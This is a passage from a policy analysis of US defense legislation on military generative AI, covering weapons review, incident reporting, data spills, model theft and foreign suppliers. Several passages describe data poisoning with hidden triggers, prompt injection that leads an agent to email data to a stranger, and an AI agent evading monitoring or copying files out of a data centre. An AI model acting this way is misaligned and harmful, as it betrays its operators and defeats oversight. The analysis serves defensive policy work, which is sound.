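In some respects, the proposal is looser than the directive. Three senior officials currently have to approve an autonomous weapon at each stage. The bill would give each review to the under secretary for research and engineering, or to someone the secretary chose, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The CDAO reports to that same under secretary. Approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". Covering variants makes sense for a missile with a new casing, but two versions of an AI model can have almost identical specifications and behave differently. The bill separately requires testing after changes, so its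 effect would depend on how strictly officials applied that requirement.

Much of the work would go to the operational test office, whose director would have to make sure that each system worked in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Lima had named the office as the CDAO's partner in finding better ways to test generative AI. But in May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. A larger legal duty would achieve little if the office lacked the staff to carry it out.

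Section 1647 would also prohibit using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon and for some monitoring of people in the United States. But under a later clause, systems outside lethal targeting "are not subject to the requirements of this section". Read literally, that clause would exempt ordinary surveillance tools, the kind at issue in the dispute with Anthropic, from the limit on domestic monitoring.

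A companion provision, section 1653, would give the secretary 180 days from enactment to issue regulations on responsibility for the use of force. The regulations would have to keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command and allow investigators to establish afterward who made the decision. They could make commanders more careful, though they would not make a model more accurate. A commander who has ten seconds to accept a recommendation is formally responsible for the decision but has little chance to evaluate it. The section partly addresses this by requiring exercises that test for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

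#### Records of failures

Section 1647 would create a central repository of incidents, based on the systems that pilots and airlines use to report safety problems. It would include near misses, such as when AI selected the wrong target but nobody fired. The repository may be the most useful part of the section, because a central office can notice an error that occurs in ten units, even if each unit may have seen it only once and dismissed it.

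The repository would have the same limits as the rest of the section. If GenAI.mil repeatedly gave mechanics the wrong repair instructions, the section would not require anyone to record it.

The House may have intended a broader program. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a department-wide "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program", whose title does not limit it to weapons. The draft also included a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and an update to the policy on autonomous systems. Combining the House program's apparent scope with the Senate's attention to near misses would be better than the Senate repository alone.

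### Helping people catch mistakes

For most office work, the main safeguard is a person who reads the output and notices errors. Three sections of the Senate committee's bill relate to how well that safeguard works.

Section 1650 would require vendors to attach clearly cited sources to the informational text and images that their AI produces for the department, and to flag propaganda outlets of foreign adversaries. The CDAO would have 180 days to write the standards. The rule suits a tool that searches a set of documents before a model answers from them, because the tool can link its answer to those documents. It suits a plain chatbot less well, because training blends the influence of an enormous number of documents and there is usually no record of where a particular sentence came from. A model that has to supply a source anyway may invent one, or cite a real document that does not support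 the claim. Hurried readers could therefore place false confidence in the citations, though careful readers would still find them helpful. The section has no exception for tools that cannot trace their sources.

Under Section 1649, the department would study whether service members lose essential skills when they rely on AI, starting by August 2027. A navigator who no longer practices without the software may be unable to tell when it is wrong, or to navigate if an enemy jams it. Researchers would measure people's performance before they used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it, and how long they took to recover. The first report would be due a year after enactment, and the findings of the long-term studies after three years. By then, many recruits may never have done the job without AI, which would make a fair comparison harder.

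Section 1643 would require annual briefings on how staff use GenAI.mil, beginning by April 2027. The dozen items it lists include prompt length and how many people finish their training, but not an error rate. It also treats follow-up questions as a sign of sophisticated use, although a user may be asking again because the first answer was wrong. The department could volunteer better measures, and SASC could easily improve the section by requiring the department to check a random sample of answers and report how many contained serious mistakes.

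Section 1543 of the fiscal 2024 act ordered a prize competition for tools that detect AI-generated content or watermark it with a hidden pattern that software can later recognize. Such tools could help an analyst decide whether a video of an attack is genuine. But a detector responds the same way to accurate and inaccurate machine-written text, so it would not help a planner decide whether a paragraph is true.

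### Senator Warren's letter about Grok

In September 2025, Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat on SASC, wrote to Hegseth about the department's agreement with xAI. Two months earlier, xAI's model Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. Warren asked why the department had chosen the company and how it would deal with false or offensive output.

The episode was a fair reason for concern about reliability, since Grok's behavior had changed suddenly after its developer altered its instructions. But only testing could show how a separate government version would perform on military work. The department added Grok to GenAI.mil less than a year after the letter.

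## Data security: protecting information, models and suppliers

"Data security" covers three risks when a military uses generative AI. Employees can leak information by typing it into a chatbot. An enemy can steal a model or tamper with it. And the company behind a model may be careless, hostile or subject to a foreign government. Each risk needs its own measures. A ban on Chinese chatbots, for example, does not stop a sergeant from pasting a deployment schedule into an American one.

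### Information that leaves in a query

A spill is the release of sensitive or classified information into a system not approved to hold it. Chatbots encourage spills because they are most useful when people supply plenty of detail. A spill can occur even if no single fact entered is classified. Under classification by aggregation, unclassified facts become classified in combination when together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

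A clerk might ask a commercial chatbot to turn four notes into a short summary. A battalion has canceled all leave from March 10. It has ordered cold-weather lubricant for 40 vehicles. Its clinic wants to finish everyone's vaccinations by March 8. A cargo ship working for the Army will dock in northern Norway on March 21. Each note is unclassified, and dozens of people may know it. The chatbot's summary states that the battalion is probably moving to Norway with 40 vehicles in mid-March. If the move is secret, the clerk now has a classified document on an unclassified computer, and the chatbot company may have a copy.

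Ordinary safeguards would probably miss this. A filter for classification markings or code words would find none, and a careful clerk checking the notes one by one would clear all four.

In 2023, the Space Force barred ChatGPT and similar tools from official computers while it looked for ways to reduce "AI aggregation risks", according to a Reuters report relayed by CoinGeek. The order did not cover personal use, so it relied on people not entering work questions when they used the tools privately.

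Task Force Lima preferred to give staff a safer tool. The CDAO's summary of its findings recommended quickly expanding two experimental chatbots, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, so that curious employees would not turn to commercial services. This was sensible advice, but it only partly addresses aggregation. An approved unclassified chatbot keeps the clerk's notes off a public service, but the chatbot's summary of them would still be a spill because the platform is not approved for classified material. The same is true of GenAI.mil today. Lima recognized that aggregation needed further research.

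#### What happened to NIPRGPT and CamoGPT

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT in June 2024, at no extra cost to the units that used it. About 700,000 people across the department eventually tried it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. But in April 2025 the Army blocked the tool from its networks, citing concerns about cybersecurity and data governance.

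The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (July 2025) confirmed that NIPRGPT had an authority to operate, the formal security approval a system needs before it may run on a department network. An official grants this approval after examining the system's protections and accepting whatever risk remains. The Army refused that risk despite the Air Force's acceptance of it.

The Army had other reasons besides the danger of hackers. Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's cloud agency, said the service was moving from experiments to regular use and needed rules for that, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI tools still had to comply with the laws on keeping records and releasing them to the public. The Army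 also had its own product to promote, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, which opened in May 2025.

The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil opened. Users' files did not move to the new platform automatically, and the Air Force had provided no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. Its memo to staff did not clearly explain what would happen to the data they left behind. NIPRGPT held 18 months of office work, which remains sensitive after people stop using the chatbot. A spokesperson said the Air Force was finalizing a plan that followed federal security standards.

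The Army returned CamoGPT to research and development after releasing the Workspace, but still offered it to staff in January 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). Both tools gave people an alternative to commercial chatbots for a time, though the user numbers do not show how many data spills the tools prevented.

#### Faster security approvals

Lima wanted approvals that every part of the department would accept, and suggested using generative AI to speed up the paperwork. Section 1521 of the fiscal 2026 act now requires timelines for approving officials' work on cloud-based systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

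Section 1622 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 bill would go further by requiring the department to adopt one standard approval process by October 2027. Officials would normally rely on security protections that another office had already checked, and would have to give written reasons for repeating the work. This is a better remedy than a deadline alone, because officials can meet a deadline by reviewing less carefully. But it might not have saved NIPRGPT, since the Army's objections about records had little to do with duplicate security checks.

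Approval also does little to protect data if a vendor can reuse what staff type. Section 1637 of the bill mostly concerns competition, but it would also bar vendors from using government data to train or improve commercial products without the department's consent. Vendors would have to certify that they complied, and could be fined or lose their contracts if they did not. Senior purchasing officials could grant exemptions for national security, and would have to notify the CDAO but not Congress.

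### Theft and tampering

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. A thief who copies the weights can run the model, strip out its safeguards and search privately for inputs that make it fail. A saboteur can instead change the model's behavior. One method is data poisoning, which plants misleading examples in the training data so that the model works normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. A poisoned model that summarizes surveillance reports might leave out any vehicle with a particular marking.

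In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in a document and needs no access to the model or its training data. The model may follow the instructions because it processes the user's request and the document as one stream of text. A chatbot may then produce a misleading summary, and an agent that reads hidden text in a supplier's invoice could email a price list to a stranger.

Congress first tried to find such weaknesses. Section 1542 of the fiscal 2024 act gave the CDAO 180 days to develop a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, for the general-purpose AI models the department was adopting. Section 1545 called for a study, within a year, of vulnerabilities in military applications of AI. Both were reasonable first steps, but the search has to be repeated for each new model.

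The fiscal 2026 act put more emphasis on prevention. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) required the secretary to put a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity into effect within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The policy must address tampering, data leaks, prompt injection and malicious code in the files that store models, and it must set training requirements for staff. The secretary also had to report to the two armed services committees by August 31 on how well the department protects its AI. The report must cover software that staff use without authorization, so it could give the committees some information about data spills.

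*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the secretary to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The standards must be stricter where theft or tampering would do more damage, and the strictest must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems. The secretary must then make the standards binding through purchasing rules. Mondaq reports that the department is to build them into its existing cybersecurity certification program for contractors. This comes close to what Jason Matheny of RAND proposed at the April 2023 hearing.

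But section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the purchasing rules. Its only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the defense committees were due to receive a status update. Neither section requires the department to publish what it sends to Congress, so a missing public document would not prove that the department was late.

#### The Senate committee's proposals

Section 1655 of the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 bill would start a program to build or retrofit prototype data centers to withstand attacks by a foreign government. The designers would also have to prepare for an AI agent inside the data center that tried to evade monitoring or copy out sensitive files. A report would be due a year after enactment. The program could eventually offer the best protection against theft, but it would first produce prototypes and cost estimates. Until then, the department would depend on its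 suppliers' existing buildings.

Under section 1642, the department's chief information officer would issue binding security standards for AI agents by December 15, 2027. The standards would specify what an agent may do, which data it may reach and how staff should contain one that misbehaves. Limits on access are particularly valuable because they work even when a prompt injection succeeds. For example, an injected instruction cannot make an agent email a price list to a stranger if the agent is unable to send email outside the department. The committee also wants agents in use across the department, and the bill would not require units to wait for the standards before deploying agents.

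Section 1645 covers what the bill calls adversarial AI, meaning deliberate attempts to manipulate or deceive AI systems. By March 2027 the secretary would name a senior official to lead this work, and that official would produce a strategy by January 2028. Congress would then receive annual briefings on matters including whether the department can detect manipulation as it happens. A single lead would help if given real authority, but the same bill makes the chief information officer responsible for the standards for agents, so the official could easily spend much of the job coordinating.

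Attackers can also use AI to find flaws in older software much faster than before. Section 1636 would require a strategy for this threat within 180 days of enactment. The department would have to test and install patches faster and decide what to do about weapons that it cannot easily update. It would also have to reconsider how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for its own use, which assumes that officials have time to deliberate. The section also warns against insufficiently tested patches, which can do as much harm as the flaws they were supposed to fix, for example by disabling a ship's radar.

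### Suppliers the department cannot trust

The fiscal 2026 act bans certain foreign AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* (U.S. Congress) gave the secretary 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to order the department to remove from its systems products made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the investment firm High Flyer, or businesses linked to High Flyer. Contractors may not use these products in work for the Pentagon.

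For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under their influence, the law only required the secretary to "consider" guidance against those that pose a national security risk. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes a prohibition on systems from those countries, which is broader than the law's text.

The secretary can waive the ban for research, testing, military operations that support national security, and "mission critical functions". The testing exception is necessary because analysts cannot study DeepSeek without running it. "Mission critical functions" could cover almost anything important. The section does not require the secretary to tell Congress about a waiver, so SASC would have to ask.

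Section 1651 of the Senate committee's bill would add ten Chinese companies to the list, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Moonshot AI. It would also require the secretary to issue guidance against other companies he finds to be a risk. It would not change the waivers. Contractors would get 90 days to comply with new guidance, but the bill sets no such period for the ten named companies. Read literally, the bill would apply the ban to their products as soon as it became law.

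The largest change concerns derivative models, which developers make by adapting another model or by training on its output. If an American firm adapts an Alibaba model and runs it on its own servers, the usual worry about foreign chatbots does not apply, because no data goes to China. But the model may still contain a hidden trigger that the firm does not know how to find. The proposed ban is therefore defensible for sensitive work, though it seems excessive for a tool that sorts cafeteria invoices. It would also be hard to enforce, since a model's answers may not reveal which model it was derived from.

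Section 1652 could help by requiring an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what a system contains. A contractor would have to give the CDAO the list before winning or renewing a contract, and produce an updated version within 48 hours of a request. The list would identify each model's supplier and lineage, the origin of the training data, the hardware and the powers of any agents. If researchers discovered that someone had poisoned a popular dataset, the department could quickly find out which of its systems had used it.

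The requirement would apply to all goods and services that "utilize artificial intelligence", with no minimum contract size. It could cover a small company whose accounting software has an AI search box, and that company may not know what data its supplier used. Developers also often treat their training data as a trade secret. A threshold based on risk would keep most of the benefit without making the department collect thousands of lists that would go unread.

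Section 1634 would cover much larger suppliers, those with at least $100 million in AI contracts with the department. They would also need to have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or used a model from a developer that had. These companies would have to report how they vet employees, who can access their models' weights, how they prevent theft, and any worrying behavior by their models, such as deception or unauthorized actions. Every 90 days they would certify that the information was still accurate.

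The section would not require companies to fix weak security. The secretary would issue guidance on insider threats, but companies could ignore it. Disclosure could still matter a great deal, because the department would see a company's practices as part of its bid and could choose another company. It is less clear which companies the section would cover, because the bill does not specify whether a contract's value means its ceiling or the amount paid. This matters for the CDAO's July 2025 prototype agreements, which have high ceilings but guarantee no spending.

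### The cost of delay

Section 1513 requires the department to weigh the cost of slowing AI down against the benefit of better security. The department's leaders openly favor speed. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Hegseth declared "speed wins" in his January 2026 strategy memo, and they urge Congress to check that the department makes this comparison seriously. According to a Lawfare article, the department has also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target what Hegseth called "anything that slows down the acceleration of AI capabilities". The same article notes that the Pentagon and Congress seem to agree on cybersecurity, since Hegseth includes secure use in his definition of responsible AI.

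Hegseth's argument is strongest for data spills, because some employees will use an unapproved tool if the approved one arrives late, so delay makes leaks worse. It is weakest for theft, because a unit that waits two months for a model loses only that time, while a developer cannot get its weights back once China has stolen them. The department should therefore approve ordinary office chatbots quickly but accept delays to protect models that contain military data or have dangerous abilities. Section 1513 allows this because its rules vary with the risk.

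#### Reporting incidents and flaws

Officials need to know how often things go wrong to make that comparison well. Section 1634 would require large contractors to notify the secretary within 72 hours of learning about an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights. The secretary would then have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees. Congress would therefore hear far sooner than it would through the annual briefings that make up much of the bill. The Senate's separate incident repository would cover only lethal autonomous weapons and targeting tools.

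Judging by its title, the reporting program in the House subcommittee draft would cover incidents and also vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that may not have been exploited yet. If the program is as broad as it appears, it could record a prompt-injection flaw that a clerk notices in a small company's translation tool. The Senate's two reporting systems would probably both miss that flaw, because the company is too small and the tool is not a weapon. A department-wide list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to spies, so the program would need strict limits on who could read it.
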